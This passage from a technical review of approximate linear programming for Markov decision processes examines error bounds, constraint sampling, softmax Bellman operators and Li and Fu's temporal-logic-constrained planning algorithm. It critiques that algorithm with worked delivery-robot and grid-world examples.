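The approximate linear program (ALP) replaces $V$ with the weighted sum of features $\Phi\theta$, so the only unknowns are the $K$ feature weights $\theta$. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed it in 1985, and *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2003) developed its theory. A feasible $\Phi\theta$ is still an upper bound on $V^*$, but usually no choice of $\theta$ matches $V^*$ at every state. The state-relevance weights then determine how the error is distributed across states.

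Suppose three locations in a row have true values of 0, 10 and 0, and the agent never leaves the location where it starts. Approximate values that must lie on a straight line cannot match all three. With most of the weight on the first location, the program returns 0, 10 and 20, which is correct for the first two locations and 20 too high for the last. Moving most of the weight to the last location gives 20, 10 and 0.

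#### How large the error can be

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error, over all states, of the best possible fit to $V^*$. If the features can produce a constant function, the ALP solution $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_s c(s)\,\big|V^*(s)-(\Phi\tilde\theta)(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where the weights add up to 1. The proof in MIT's *Lecture Note 16* (2004) takes the best fit, which may violate the Bellman inequalities, and adds the constant $\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ to every value. The constant raises the left side of each inequality by only $\gamma$ times as much as the right side, which is enough to make all of them hold. The shifted fit is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from $V^*$, and the ALP finds a feasible solution with at most that weighted error.

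The ALP's weighted error is at most 20 times the worst error of the best fit for $\gamma=0.9$, and at most 200 times for $\gamma=0.99$. If the possible fits do not include a constant function, the ALP may have no feasible solution, even if some fit is close to $V^*$. The nine bell-shaped features in Li and Fu's grid-world tests do not include a constant, so this bound does not directly apply to those tests.

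The lecture note points out that $\varepsilon$ is typically huge in large problems, because one badly fitted state is enough to make it large. De Farias and Van Roy's 2003 paper therefore gives a bound that tolerates larger errors in some states. It uses a Lyapunov function, a positive function $L$ that tends to shrink as the system runs:

$$\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)L(s')\le\beta L(s),\qquad \beta<1.$$

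If the features can produce $L$, the weighted error is at most

$$\frac{2\sum_s c(s)L(s)}{1-\beta}\;\min_\theta\max_s\frac{|V^*(s)-(\Phi\theta)(s)|}{L(s)}.$$

In a queueing system, $L$ can grow with the length of the queue. An error of 1,000 for an extremely long queue then has little effect if $L$ is large there and such queues have little weight. Setting $L=1$ everywhere gives $\beta=\gamma$ and recovers the simpler bound. For problems with average instead of discounted costs, de Farias and Van Roy developed a related program whose error bound does not require a Lyapunov condition.

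#### Too many inequalities

The ALP has few unknowns but still has one inequality per state–action pair. In *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, de Farias and Van Roy (2004) show that a random sample of

$$m\ge\frac{4}{\epsilon}\Big(K\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

inequalities is enough for a useful guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ that satisfies the sampled inequalities violates at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all of them, measured by the sampling distribution. With 100 features and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, the formula gives about 286,000 samples. The warehouse model has 6.4 million inequalities, but the required sample would be the same for a model a thousand times larger.

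Violating even a few inequalities can invalidate the upper bound. De Farias and Van Roy show that the sampled program can have nearly the same weighted error as the full ALP, but this result uses a sampling distribution based on an optimal policy. They call relying on this idealised choice a major weakness, since the planner is still looking for an optimal policy.

Allowing some violations of the inequalities can improve the approximation. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012) argue that a few rarely visited or pathological states can distort the ALP solution everywhere else, so their program allows a limited average violation. In Tetris, its controllers performed about ten times better than those from the ALP. However, the approximate values are no longer guaranteed to be bounds.

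### Replacing the maximum with a softmax

The maximum in the Bellman update has kinks where the best action changes, which is inconvenient for a method that follows gradients. Li and Fu replace it with the softmax Bellman operator

$$(\mathcal{B}V)(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau\big),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The temperature $\tau>0$ controls the smoothing, and the ordinary maximum returns as $\tau$ approaches 0. The largest term in the sum is $\exp(\max_a Q/\tau)$ and there are $|A|$ terms, so

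$$\max_a Q(s,a)\;\le\;(\mathcal{B}V)(s)\;\le\;\max_a Q(s,a)+\tau\log|A| .$$

Repeated updates converge to a fixed point, written $V^*_\tau$ here. Each update adds at most $\tau\log|A|$, and discounting reduces the effect of later additions, so the total gap is at most a geometric series:

$$V^*(s)\;\le\;V^*_\tau(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)+\frac{\tau\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The upper limit is reached when all actions are equally good everywhere. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$, it is about 13.9. With $\tau=5$, the temperature in Li and Fu's grid-world tests, it is about 69, more than two-thirds of the reward of 100 for reaching the goal in those tests.

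The softmax operator $\mathcal{B}$ preserves the order of value functions, just as $T$ does. Any $V$ with $\mathcal{B}V\le V$ is therefore an upper bound on $V^*_\tau$, and hence on $V^*$. The ALP's simpler error bound also holds with $V^*_\tau$ in place of $V^*$, because adding a constant $k$ to every value raises $\mathcal{B}V$ by exactly $\gamma k$. The program is nonlinear but, with fixed state-relevance weights, still convex, so every local minimum is global.

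#### The softmax policy

Li and Fu compute the policy from the approximate values with the formula

$$\pi(a\mid s;\theta)=\exp\big((Q(s,a;\theta)-V(s;\theta))/\tau\big).$$

For each state, these numbers add up to $\exp\big((\mathcal{B}V(s)-V(s))/\tau\big)$. The sum is 1 only if the Bellman inequality is tight, meaning that $\mathcal{B}V(s)=V(s)$. If $V(s)$ is one unit higher than $\mathcal{B}V(s)$ and $\tau=1$, the sum is about 0.37, so the numbers are not probabilities. Dividing them by their sum turns them into probabilities, and is equivalent to replacing $V(s)$ in the formula with $\mathcal{B}V(s)$.

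For the delivery robot with $\tau=1$ and no constraint, the softmax value of the depot is 10.02. The corresponding policy takes the short route 98.2% of the time and the long route 1.8% of the time. Its expected reward is 9.93, and its crash probability is 0.197, almost four times the limit.

### Which states should count most

A planner usually wants a good policy, and accurate values matter only because they help to find one. De Farias and Van Roy's 2003 paper relates the two. Let $V$ satisfy $V\ge TV$, let $u$ be the policy that picks the best action according to $V$, and let $\nu$ be the starting distribution. Then

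$$\sum_s\nu(s)\big(V^*(s)-V^u(s)\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_u(s)\big(V(s)-V^*(s)\big),$$

where $d_u(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the discounted frequency with which $u$ visits state $s$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and $V$ is too high by 0.5 on average over these visits, the policy loses at most 5 units of reward. Errors in states that the policy never visits do not enter the bound.

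This suggests using the visit frequencies as state-relevance weights. Taylor, Geer and Piekut (2014), in *An Analysis of State-Relevance Weights and Sampling Distributions on L1-Regularized Approximate Linear Programming Approximation Accuracy*, reach a similar conclusion for a variant of the ALP that selects its own features. Their example is an aircraft, which in normal flight stays within a small fraction of its possible attitudes and speeds. They also note that states sampled more often receive more weight, whether or not the designer intends it.

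#### Weights that depend on the policy

The frequencies in the bound belong to the policy that the ALP produces, but the planner has to choose the weights before running the ALP. De Farias and Weber (2008), in *Choosing the Cost Vector of the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, look for weights that match the resulting policy's visit frequencies. They prove that such weights exist if the method adds some randomness to both the weights and the actions, which they choose with a softmax. They also prove that, without this randomness, some weights and a corresponding ALP solution give a similar performance bound.

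A natural way to find such weights is to solve the ALP, simulate the resulting policy, update the weights based on the states it visits, and repeat. De Farias and Weber tested this on a network of eight queues. Performance differed by more than 50% between the starting weights and the best ones. The iteration reached policies with fewer than 150 customers in the system on average, compared with 153 to 168 for simple scheduling rules and 134 for the best ALP policy found by searching over parameters. The procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

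*Self-guided Approximate Linear Programs* (Pakiman, Nadarajah and colleagues, 2020) found that this approach became unstable on inventory problems with five and ten state variables. The paper's alternative adds random features in each round and requires the new bound to be at least as tight as the previous one in every state. Its policies were within 7.5% of optimal, whereas a single ALP with random features had optimality gaps of 5.9% to 27.7%.

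De Farias and Weber show that the ALP has the same solution for all positive weights if each feature is nonzero only within its own group of states and the groups do not overlap. The planner can then use any positive weights. This result covers the common practice of giving every state in a group the same value.

#### Li and Fu's claim about tightness

Li and Fu weight each state by how often the current policy visits it, and update these weights throughout the search. They justify this with the 2003 performance bound, but they also claim that no fixed weights give a smaller minimum weighted error than these visit weights. Li repeats the claim in the thesis.

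Weighting states by their discounted visit frequencies identifies the errors that matter for the policy, but it does not make the weighted error as small as possible. Suppose state A earns nothing and leads to state B, which earns 1 per step forever, and $\gamma=0.9$. The true values are 9 for A and 10 for B. If the only feature is a constant, the best upper bound is 10 in both states, which is too high by 1 in A and exact in B. An agent starting in A has discounted visit frequencies of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the error under these weights is 0.1. With all the weight on B, the error is 0.

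Letting the weights change with $\theta$ causes a further problem. For fixed weights, minimising $\sum_s c(s)V(s;\theta)$ is equivalent to minimising the weighted error, because the two differ by the constant $\sum_s c(s)V^*_\tau(s)$. If the weights depend on $\theta$, this term is no longer constant, and changing $\theta$ can lower the objective by shifting the weights towards states with low values.

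Suppose a robot chooses between two rooms, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 1, and the run then ends. Take $\tau=1$, ignore discounting and weight each state by its probability of being visited. With correct values for the rooms, the robot almost always chooses the better one, and the objective is 20.00. If the poor room's estimated value rises from 1 to 7.78, the robot goes there 9.8% of the time. The objective falls to 19.89, its minimum, but the robot's average reward also falls, from 10.00 to 9.12. Li and Fu's gradient includes the effect of $\theta$ on the visit probabilities, so their search would move toward this worse policy.

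Weighting states by how often they are visited also allows large errors in rarely visited states. An overestimate of 50 in a state that receives 0.1% of the visits adds only 0.05 to the objective. That state might be the last one before a crash, where a misleading value could matter a great deal for a safety constraint.

Weights close to zero can also weaken numerical guarantees. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem with log barrier function* (2025) replaces the inequalities with a logarithmic penalty of size $\eta$. The upper bound on the largest error is proportional to $\eta$ divided by the smallest weight in the objective.

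### Adding the temporal-logic constraint

With the translated formula included, Li and Fu's program is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\ &\sum_s c(s)V(s;\theta)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\mathcal{B}V(s;\theta)\le V(s;\theta) &&\text{for all } s\in S,\\ &\Pr\big(D(s,k;\theta)\ge\alpha\big)\le\beta &&\text{for all } s\in Y,\end{aligned}$$

where $Y$ is the set of states in which the formula must hold. The probability in the last line refers to runs of the softmax policy computed from $V(\cdot\,;\theta)$.

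The values in this program are upper bounds on the softmax optimum, and they also determine the policy. Without the constraint, values close to $V^*_\tau$ give a policy close to the softmax optimum. If the unconstrained policy violates the constraint, the values have to move away from $V^*_\tau$ to change the policy, and the Bellman inequality only allows them to move up, which loosens the bound.

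The program therefore cannot return the best values for the constrained problem. The delivery robot can earn at most 6.67 within its crash limit, but the depot's value in the program is never below 10.02. The objective measures the distance from the unconstrained optimum, not the reward the constrained policy earns. A lemma in Li's thesis shows that, for fixed weights, the constrained program minimises the weighted distance between $V(\cdot\,;\theta)$ and the fixed point of the softmax operator, which is the optimum without the constraint.

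The ALP's error bound does not carry over either. Its proof adds a constant to all values to satisfy the Bellman inequalities. This raises every $Q(s,a)$ equally, so the normalised policy stays the same, and if it violated the PCTL constraint before the shift, it still does.

### The delivery robot under Li and Fu's program

Li and Fu's formulas give exact figures for the delivery robot, although they do not work through an example this small. The model has four states: "depot" and the end states "delivered", "crashed" and "waited". Both routes lead to "delivered" unless the robot crashes. Each end state has a single action, which keeps the robot there for no reward, so the state's true value is 0. The Bellman inequality for an end state is $\gamma V\le V$, which allows any value of 0 or more when $\gamma<1$.

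Each state has its own parameter, so there is no approximation error. The weights are equal, $\tau=1$, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for discounting not to affect the rounded figures. The policy is the normalised one. If $x$, $y$ and $w$ are the values of "delivered", "crashed" and "waited", the three actions at the depot have the values

$$Q(\text{short})=10+0.8x+0.2y,\qquad Q(\text{long})=6+0.98x+0.02y,\qquad Q(\text{wait})=w.$$

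The end-state values cannot be negative, so the program cannot reduce the value of the short route below 10. It must instead overestimate the value of another action. Raising $y$ would favour the short route, so the only values left to raise are $x$ and $w$.

Raising $w$ alone meets the crash limit when

$$0.2e^{10}+0.02e^{6}\le 0.05\,(e^{10}+e^{6}+e^{w}),$$

which gives $w\approx 11.09$. The depot's value is then 11.39. The robot takes the short route with probability 0.250 and the long route with probability 0.005, and waits with probability 0.746. Its crash probability is exactly 0.05 and its expected reward is 2.52.

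Raising $x$ instead could produce the optimal mixture of the two routes, but $x$ would have to be large. Each unit added to $x$ raises the value of the long route by only 0.18 more than that of the short route, so the robot would take the long route five times as often as the short one only when $x$ reached about 31.2.

| Value that the program raises | Raised to | Value of the depot | Sum of all values | Expected reward |
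|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waited" | 11.09 | 11.39 | 22.48 | 2.52 |
| "delivered" | 31.16 | 36.72 | 67.89 | 6.67 |

The program minimises the sum of the values, so its solution is the policy that mostly waits. Combining the two changes does not lower the sum. The robot loses 4.15 units of reward, or 62% of what it could earn within the limit, even though the features and the optimisation are both exact.

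The problem persists under other settings. As the temperature approaches 0, the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time and waits otherwise, earning a reward of 2.5. Weighting the states by expected visits gives the same policy as weighting them equally.

Changing how the model labels its states does affect the result. If deliveries by the short and long routes ended in separate states, the program could raise the value of the long route's end state alone. A value of 5.72 would be enough, the sum would fall to 17.52, and the robot would earn 6.67. The program's policy earns more than twice as much in one model as in the other, although both have the same actions, rewards and crash probabilities.

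The policy formula as Li and Fu print it would give a worse result. The program could leave all end states at 0 and raise only the depot's value to 11.39. The formula would then give 0.250 for the short route, 0.005 for the long route and almost nothing for waiting. These numbers satisfy the crash limit but add up to only 0.254. Once they are normalised, the robot takes the short route 98.2% of the time and crashes with probability 0.197. An implementation must therefore normalise the policy before checking the constraint.

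### Charging for risk in the Bellman inequality

The mismatch disappears if the program bounds the Lagrangian instead of the unconstrained reward. For an expected-cost constraint $\mathbb{E}[D]\le p$, this means subtracting $\lambda d(s,a)$ from each reward and treating the multiplier as another unknown:

$$\min_{V,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_s\mu(s)V(s)+\lambda p\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(s,a)-\lambda d(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\le V(s).$$

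This is still a linear program, and its objective is the Lagrangian's upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. For the delivery robot, its minimum is again 6.67, at the multiplier of 22.2. The program can now lower the value of a risky action directly, so it doesn't need to inflate the value of waiting. It can also use features instead of the table and still give an upper bound.

This version discounts the cost at the same rate as the reward, so it would understate the probability of a late crash in a longer task. As in the exact case, risk-sensitive formulas require the state to include the accumulated cost, and the planner still has to find the right mixture of policies after finding the multiplier.

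## The sampling algorithm and its grid-world tests

Li and Fu's optimization program has a Bellman inequality for every state, and its temporal-logic constraint contains a probability over all possible runs. Their algorithm replaces both with averages over simulated runs. It uses the same runs to estimate the gradient for updating the feature weights $\theta$.

### The steps of the algorithm

Li and Fu first combine the many inequalities into two numbers. For each inequality they keep only the amount by which it fails, written $x_+=\max(x,0)$, and average this amount over randomly chosen states:

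$$G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\Delta_1}\big[(\mathcal{B}V(s;\theta)-V(s;\theta))_+\big],\qquad H(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\Delta_2}\big[(\Pr(D(s)\ge\alpha)-\beta)_+\big].$$

The distribution $\Delta_1$ covers all states, and $\Delta_2$ covers the set $Y$ of states in which the formula must hold. $G$ is zero only if the Bellman inequality holds everywhere, and $H$ is zero only if the constraint holds throughout $Y$. The algorithm then minimises an augmented Lagrangian, which adds squared violations to the usual Lagrangian:

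$$L(\theta)=\sum_s c(s;\theta)V(s;\theta)+\lambda_1G(\theta)+\lambda_2H(\theta)+\frac{\nu}{2}\big(G(\theta)^2+H(\theta)^2\big).$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are multipliers and $\nu$ is a penalty. One round of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Simulate a batch of runs under the current policy. States appear in these runs as often as the policy visits them, so a sum along the runs replaces the weighted sum of values.
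2. Simulate a second batch that starts from states in $Y$, for example with each of these states equally likely.
3. Estimate both violations. At each state in the first batch, compute how far $\mathcal{B}V$ exceeds $V$. For each starting state in the second batch, take the fraction of runs whose cost reaches $\alpha$ and compute how far it exceeds $\beta$.
4. Insert these estimates into the augmented Lagrangian.
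5. Estimate its gradient and move $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until $\theta$ barely changes.
6. Raise the multipliers in proportion to the remaining violations: $\lambda_1\leftarrow\lambda_1+\nu G$ and $\lambda_2\leftarrow\lambda_2+\nu H$.
7. Multiply $\nu$ by a factor $b>1$ if either violation is still more than about a quarter of its value in the previous round. Then return to step 1.

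Steps 1 to 5 form an inner loop, and steps 6 and 7 belong to an outer loop. In the thesis, Li tightens the stopping tolerance of the inner loop by a constant factor each time. The outer loop stops when the gradient is below a thousandth of the current tolerance, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Because $G$ and $H$ are never negative, the multipliers never fall. Suppose $\beta=0.8$, $\nu=500$, and 84 of 100 runs reach the cost threshold. The violation is 0.04, so $\lambda_2$ rises by 20. If only 70 runs reach the threshold in the next round, $\lambda_2$ stays the same.

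In principle, a multiplier that is higher than necessary does not change the solution, because the Lagrangian penalizes only the excess over the limit. For the delivery robot, no fixed penalty per crash made the best mixture of routes the unique optimal policy. A penalty on only the part of the crash probability above 0.05 does so for any multiplier above 22.2. Ordinary dynamic programming cannot apply this penalty one step at a time, because the excess depends on the whole policy, but the excess can be estimated from simulated runs.

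The published algorithm's gradient formulas do not match the augmented Lagrangian they are derived from. The Lagrangian squares the average violation, while the gradient formulas square each state's violation separately. If one state in 100 violates its inequality by 10 and the rest have no violation, the square of the average is 0.01 and the average of the squares is 1. Both penalties are zero when there are no violations, but the second penalizes a large violation at a single state much more heavily.

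The other mismatch concerns the step sizes. Li and Fu print the rule $\eta^{k+1}=\eta^k/k$. With an initial step size of 0.1, this gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.017 and so on, which add up to only 0.27, but the convergence theorem assumes that the sum is infinite. The rule $\eta^k=0.1/k$ would satisfy that assumption and may be what they intended.

### How to differentiate the probability of exceeding a cost

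The constraint contains the indicator $\mathbf{1}(D(\rho)\ge\alpha)$, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the cost of a run $\rho$ reaches the threshold. A jump has no useful derivative. But changing $\theta$ does not change the cost of a given run, only the probability that the run occurs. The indicator is therefore a fixed number for each run, and only the run's probability $p(\rho;\theta)$ needs differentiating:

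$$\nabla_\theta\Pr(D\ge\alpha)=\sum_\rho \mathbf{1}(D(\rho)\ge\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta p(\rho;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(D(\rho)\ge\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(\rho;\theta)\big].$$

The last step uses the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the sum into an average that simulation can estimate. This is called the likelihood-ratio method. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out, which leaves

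$$\nabla_\theta\log p(\rho;\theta)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta).$$

Suppose the delivery robot chooses the short route with probability $q=0.5$ and the long route otherwise. The derivatives of $\log q$ and $\log(1-q)$ are then 2 and $-2$. In 1,000 trips, about 100 crashes occur on the short route and 10 on the long one. The estimate is $(100\cdot2-10\cdot2)/1000=0.18$, which is the true rate at which the crash probability rises with $q$.

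The method uses only the total cost of each run, so it can estimate the gradient of a chance constraint even though the indicator cannot be split into costs for individual steps. It does this without adding the accumulated cost to the state. However, every action in a run gets the same credit or blame for the outcome, which makes the estimates noisy.

The gradient of the objective has two parts, because $\theta$ affects both the probabilities of runs and the approximate values along them. If $f(\rho;\theta)$ is the sum of the values and Bellman penalties along a run, the gradient is

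$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(\rho;\theta)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(\rho;\theta)\Big].$$

The first part can steer the robot toward states with low values, as in the example with two rooms.

### Where the algorithm needs a transition model

Li and Fu's algorithm does not learn such a policy from a black-box simulator, which produces runs without revealing the transition probabilities, though they ask in their introduction whether a planner could. The transition probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, but the policy still depends on them. To choose an action in state $s$, the robot needs $Q(s,a;\theta)$ for every action, and each of these values includes an average of the approximate value over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities.

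The gradient of the policy needs the same information. Let $\bar\Phi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')$ be the average features of the next state. For the normalised softmax policy,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s;\theta)=\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\Big(\bar\Phi(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s;\theta)\,\bar\Phi(s,b)\Big).$$

The softmax update $\mathcal{B}V(s)$ also averages over next states for every action, including actions the robot did not take, so Li calls the algorithm "model-based" in the thesis.

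The algorithm needs transition probabilities only for the states it visits, so it never has to list the whole model. One could estimate them by trying each action repeatedly in a simulator that can restart from any state. Errors in these estimates would tend to make $\mathcal{B}V$ too high, because the softmax is convex.

### Actor–critic methods for temporal-logic tasks

Li and Fu credit the 2015 article by Wang and colleagues with the first ADP method for temporal-logic tasks. In this actor–critic method, the critic uses simulated runs to estimate how the expected cost depends on the robot's actions, and the actor adjusts the policy based on this estimate.

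*Least Squares Temporal Difference Actor-Critic Methods with Applications to Robot Motion Control* (Moazzez Estanjini, Ding and colleagues, 2011) presents such an algorithm for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The method converts the success probability into an expected cost. Whenever the robot enters an unsafe state, it incurs a cost of 1 and returns to the start, and the process ends when it reaches the goal. If the expected cost is $J$, a single attempt succeeds with probability $1/(J+1)$. For example, a robot that succeeds in 80% of attempts fails on average 0.25 times before its first success, so $J = 0.25$.

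The policy has only two parameters. One weights safety, measured by the share of nearby cells that are safe, and the other weights progress toward the goal. On a 50 by 50 grid, the policy reached a goal with probability 90.3%, compared with 99.9988% for the exact optimum. The difference is less than ten percentage points, but it makes failure about 8,000 times as likely. The exact method could have met a hard constraint requiring 95% success, but the two-parameter policy would have violated it.

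*Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2012), a technical report with the same title as the 2015 article, extended the approach to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes properties of single runs. The simulated robot had to collect data and upload it, avoid unsafe regions until the upload, and enter risky regions only if it later reached valuable data. The model had 608 states and the automaton that recorded progress through the task had 17, so their product had 10,336 states.

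The exact solution completed the task with probability 92%, and the actor–critic policy with probability 75%. The actor–critic method computed transition probabilities for at most 1,100 state–action pairs, compared with about 30,000 for the exact method. This reduction matters when each set of probabilities requires many simulations. Ding and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each action in each state to build the full model.

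Unlike the softmax policy of Li and Fu, this policy can choose actions knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. However, the method has no separate reward to maximise and no required level of success, so it does not address the trade-off between reward and a hard constraint.

### Policy gradients under chance constraints

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) address a trade-off of this kind in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They minimise an expected cost subject to a limit $\beta$ on the probability that a second cost $D$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, $\Pr(D\ge\alpha)\le\beta$. They adjust the policy's parameters directly rather than deriving the policy from an approximate value function.

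Let $C(\rho)$ be the cost to minimise and $D(\rho)$ the cost in the constraint. After simulating $N$ runs, their policy-gradient algorithm makes two updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta\log p(\rho_i;\theta)\Big(C(\rho_i)+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}(D(\rho_i)\ge\alpha)\Big),$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\zeta\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf{1}(D(\rho_i)\ge\alpha)-\beta\Big).$$

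The first update treats a run that reaches the threshold as if it had an extra cost of $\lambda$. The second update raises $\lambda$ if more runs reach the threshold than the limit allows and lowers it if fewer do. The algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and a ceiling, and doubles the ceiling if $\lambda$ settles there.

The step size $\zeta$ shrinks faster than $\eta$, so the policy has almost adapted to the current multiplier before the multiplier changes much. Li and Fu's nested loops serve a similar purpose. Chow and colleagues also assume that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint.

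Both algorithms use the indicator in the same way, but their objectives differ. Chow and colleagues estimate the cost of the policy that the agent follows, while Li and Fu minimise an upper bound on the value without the constraint. Li and Fu prefer approximate value iteration because PCTL describes global properties, which are often hard to enforce with local policy search, but their convergence theorem guarantees only a local optimum.

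Chow and colleagues also give an actor–critic version that adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget starts at $\alpha$ and falls with every cost, and a run that ends with none left receives a penalty of $\lambda$. The policy can therefore choose safer actions when the budget is nearly exhausted. Li and Fu's memoryless policy cannot do this, although both algorithms use each run's total cost during training.

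A later paper applies the likelihood-ratio method to safety over a whole run. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient of the probability that every state in a run of $T$ steps is safe:

$$\nabla_\theta\Pr(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}(s_1,\dots,s_T\text{ are safe})\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\theta)\Big],$$

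for a run that starts in a safe state. They believe this to be the first explicit gradient for such constraints. It is, however, closely related to the formula of Chow and colleagues. If each unsafe state costs 1 and the threshold is 1, reaching the threshold means leaving the safe set at least once. The gradient of the probability of staying safe is then the negative of theirs.

The two versions have the same average, but their variances can differ greatly. For the delivery robot with $q=0.5$, counting safe trips gives almost nine times the variance of counting crashes, because 89% of trips are safe and each safe trip contributes $2$ or $-2$. When violations are rare, it is therefore usually better to count them or to subtract a baseline from the indicator.

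### The test without a constraint

Li and Fu first tested their algorithm on a grid with obstacles but no temporal-logic constraint. A robot starts at $[0,0]$ and must reach a goal at $[8,10]$ by moving up, down, left or right. It arrives in the intended cell with probability $1-0.1N$, where $N$ is the number of neighbouring cells, including its own. If only the four adjacent cells count as neighbours, a robot away from the walls moves as intended half the time. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. An action earns a reward of 100 if its probability of taking the robot to the goal is above 0.5.

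The approximate value function uses nine bell-shaped features, centred on the points whose coordinates are 0, 5 or 10. Each feature has the value

$$\phi_j(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\text{SP}(s,c_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad\sigma=5,$$

where $\text{SP}(s,c_j)$ is the length of the shortest path from cell $s$ to the centre $c_j$. The feature is 1 at its centre, 0.61 five steps away and 0.14 ten steps away. Using path length instead of straight-line distance means that two cells on opposite sides of an obstacle can have quite different features.

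The temperature was $\tau=5$, the initial penalty was 10 and its growth factor was 1.1. Each inner iteration used 30 simulated runs. In one example, the algorithm finished after four outer iterations, with 164, 24, 8 and 1 inner iterations, for a total of 197 gradient steps and 5,910 runs. The grid was small enough for exact softmax value iteration, which provided the true values for comparison. The test therefore measured accuracy but did not show that the method can handle a model too large to solve exactly.

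The runs lasted at most six steps, but the robot needs at least 18 moves to reach the goal from the start. If every run began at $[0,0]$, the algorithm would never check the Bellman inequality near the goal, where the robot earns its reward. Li's thesis describes runs that start from a distribution over all states, which avoids this problem. With such short runs, how often each state is sampled would depend heavily on that distribution, and would differ from how often a robot that always starts at $[0,0]$ visits it.

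Li and Fu repeated the experiment 100 times, starting with all feature weights at zero. They report that the average approximate value was always above the true value, as expected of an upper bound. This cannot be true at the start, when every approximate value is zero and the true softmax values are positive. Li corrects this in the thesis, writing that the average is above the true value after convergence. An average above the true value also does not show that the bound held in every experiment or every cell.

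The approximation error tended to be very small in cells that the computed policy visited often. Li and Fu attribute this to their state-relevance weights. The pattern fits that explanation, but they did not repeat the test with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the weights rather than the positions of the nine features.

### The test with a constraint

The second test added two regions, A and B, and the formula

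$$A\Rightarrow P_{\ge\delta}\big(\mathsf{X}\,C_{\le13}[\mathsf{F}^{\le14}B]\big).$$

From region A, the robot must reach B with probability at least $\delta$ within 14 steps and at a cost of at most 13, counted from the next step. Every action costs 1, so the cost limit requires the robot to arrive within 13 steps and makes the 14-step deadline redundant. The test is therefore equivalent to one with a bounded "eventually" formula, and it does not show how the algorithm handles costs that vary between actions.

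Li and Fu kept the features and most settings from the first test. They set the initial penalties to 500 for violating the formula and 10 for violating the Bellman inequalities. Each iteration used the same 30 short runs and another 100 runs of length 15 starting in A. By comparison, Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled runs in a purchasing problem with a 95% requirement.

With $\delta=0.2$, the algorithm again finished after four outer iterations. Li and Fu show two runs of the resulting policy. In one, the robot visits A and then reaches B within the cost limit. In the other, it goes directly to the goal without visiting A, so the requirement does not apply.

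They then computed a policy for each of four required levels and simulated 20,000 runs from A.

| Required probability $\delta$ | Runs that satisfied the cost condition | Frequency | Margin above the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,130 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 2,227 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 4,581 | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 7,410 | 0.371 | 0.071 |

All four policies met their required level. The standard error of each frequency is below 0.004, so even the smallest margin, 0.011, is unlikely to be due to chance in the 20,000 evaluation runs. However, the table combines all runs from A, so if A contains several cells, the average could hide one that falls short.

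The required levels are also low. Even the strictest policy fails in 63% of runs, whereas a safety requirement might allow failure in 5% or less. Li and Fu do not give the highest probability any policy could achieve, so it is unclear how hard a level of 0.3 is to reach on this grid.

#### Why a stricter requirement led to less satisfaction

Raising the required level from 0 to 0.1 reduced the frequency of satisfying the condition from 0.157 to 0.111. The policy computed for level 0, which imposes no requirement, already exceeded 0.1. If that policy was optimal without a requirement, and every cell in A met the 0.1 level, it was also optimal with the requirement, and an exact solver would have returned a different policy only if several tied for the best objective.

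Li and Fu suggest that the choice of function approximation may explain the irregular pattern, but Li omits this suggestion from the thesis. The features alone cannot explain the drop, because both policies used the same nine features and the policy for level 0 remained available at level 0.1. More likely, the search stopped at different local optima, or random differences between the training runs led it to different policies. Training several policies at each level would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and Fu report only one frequency per level.

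#### The missing rewards

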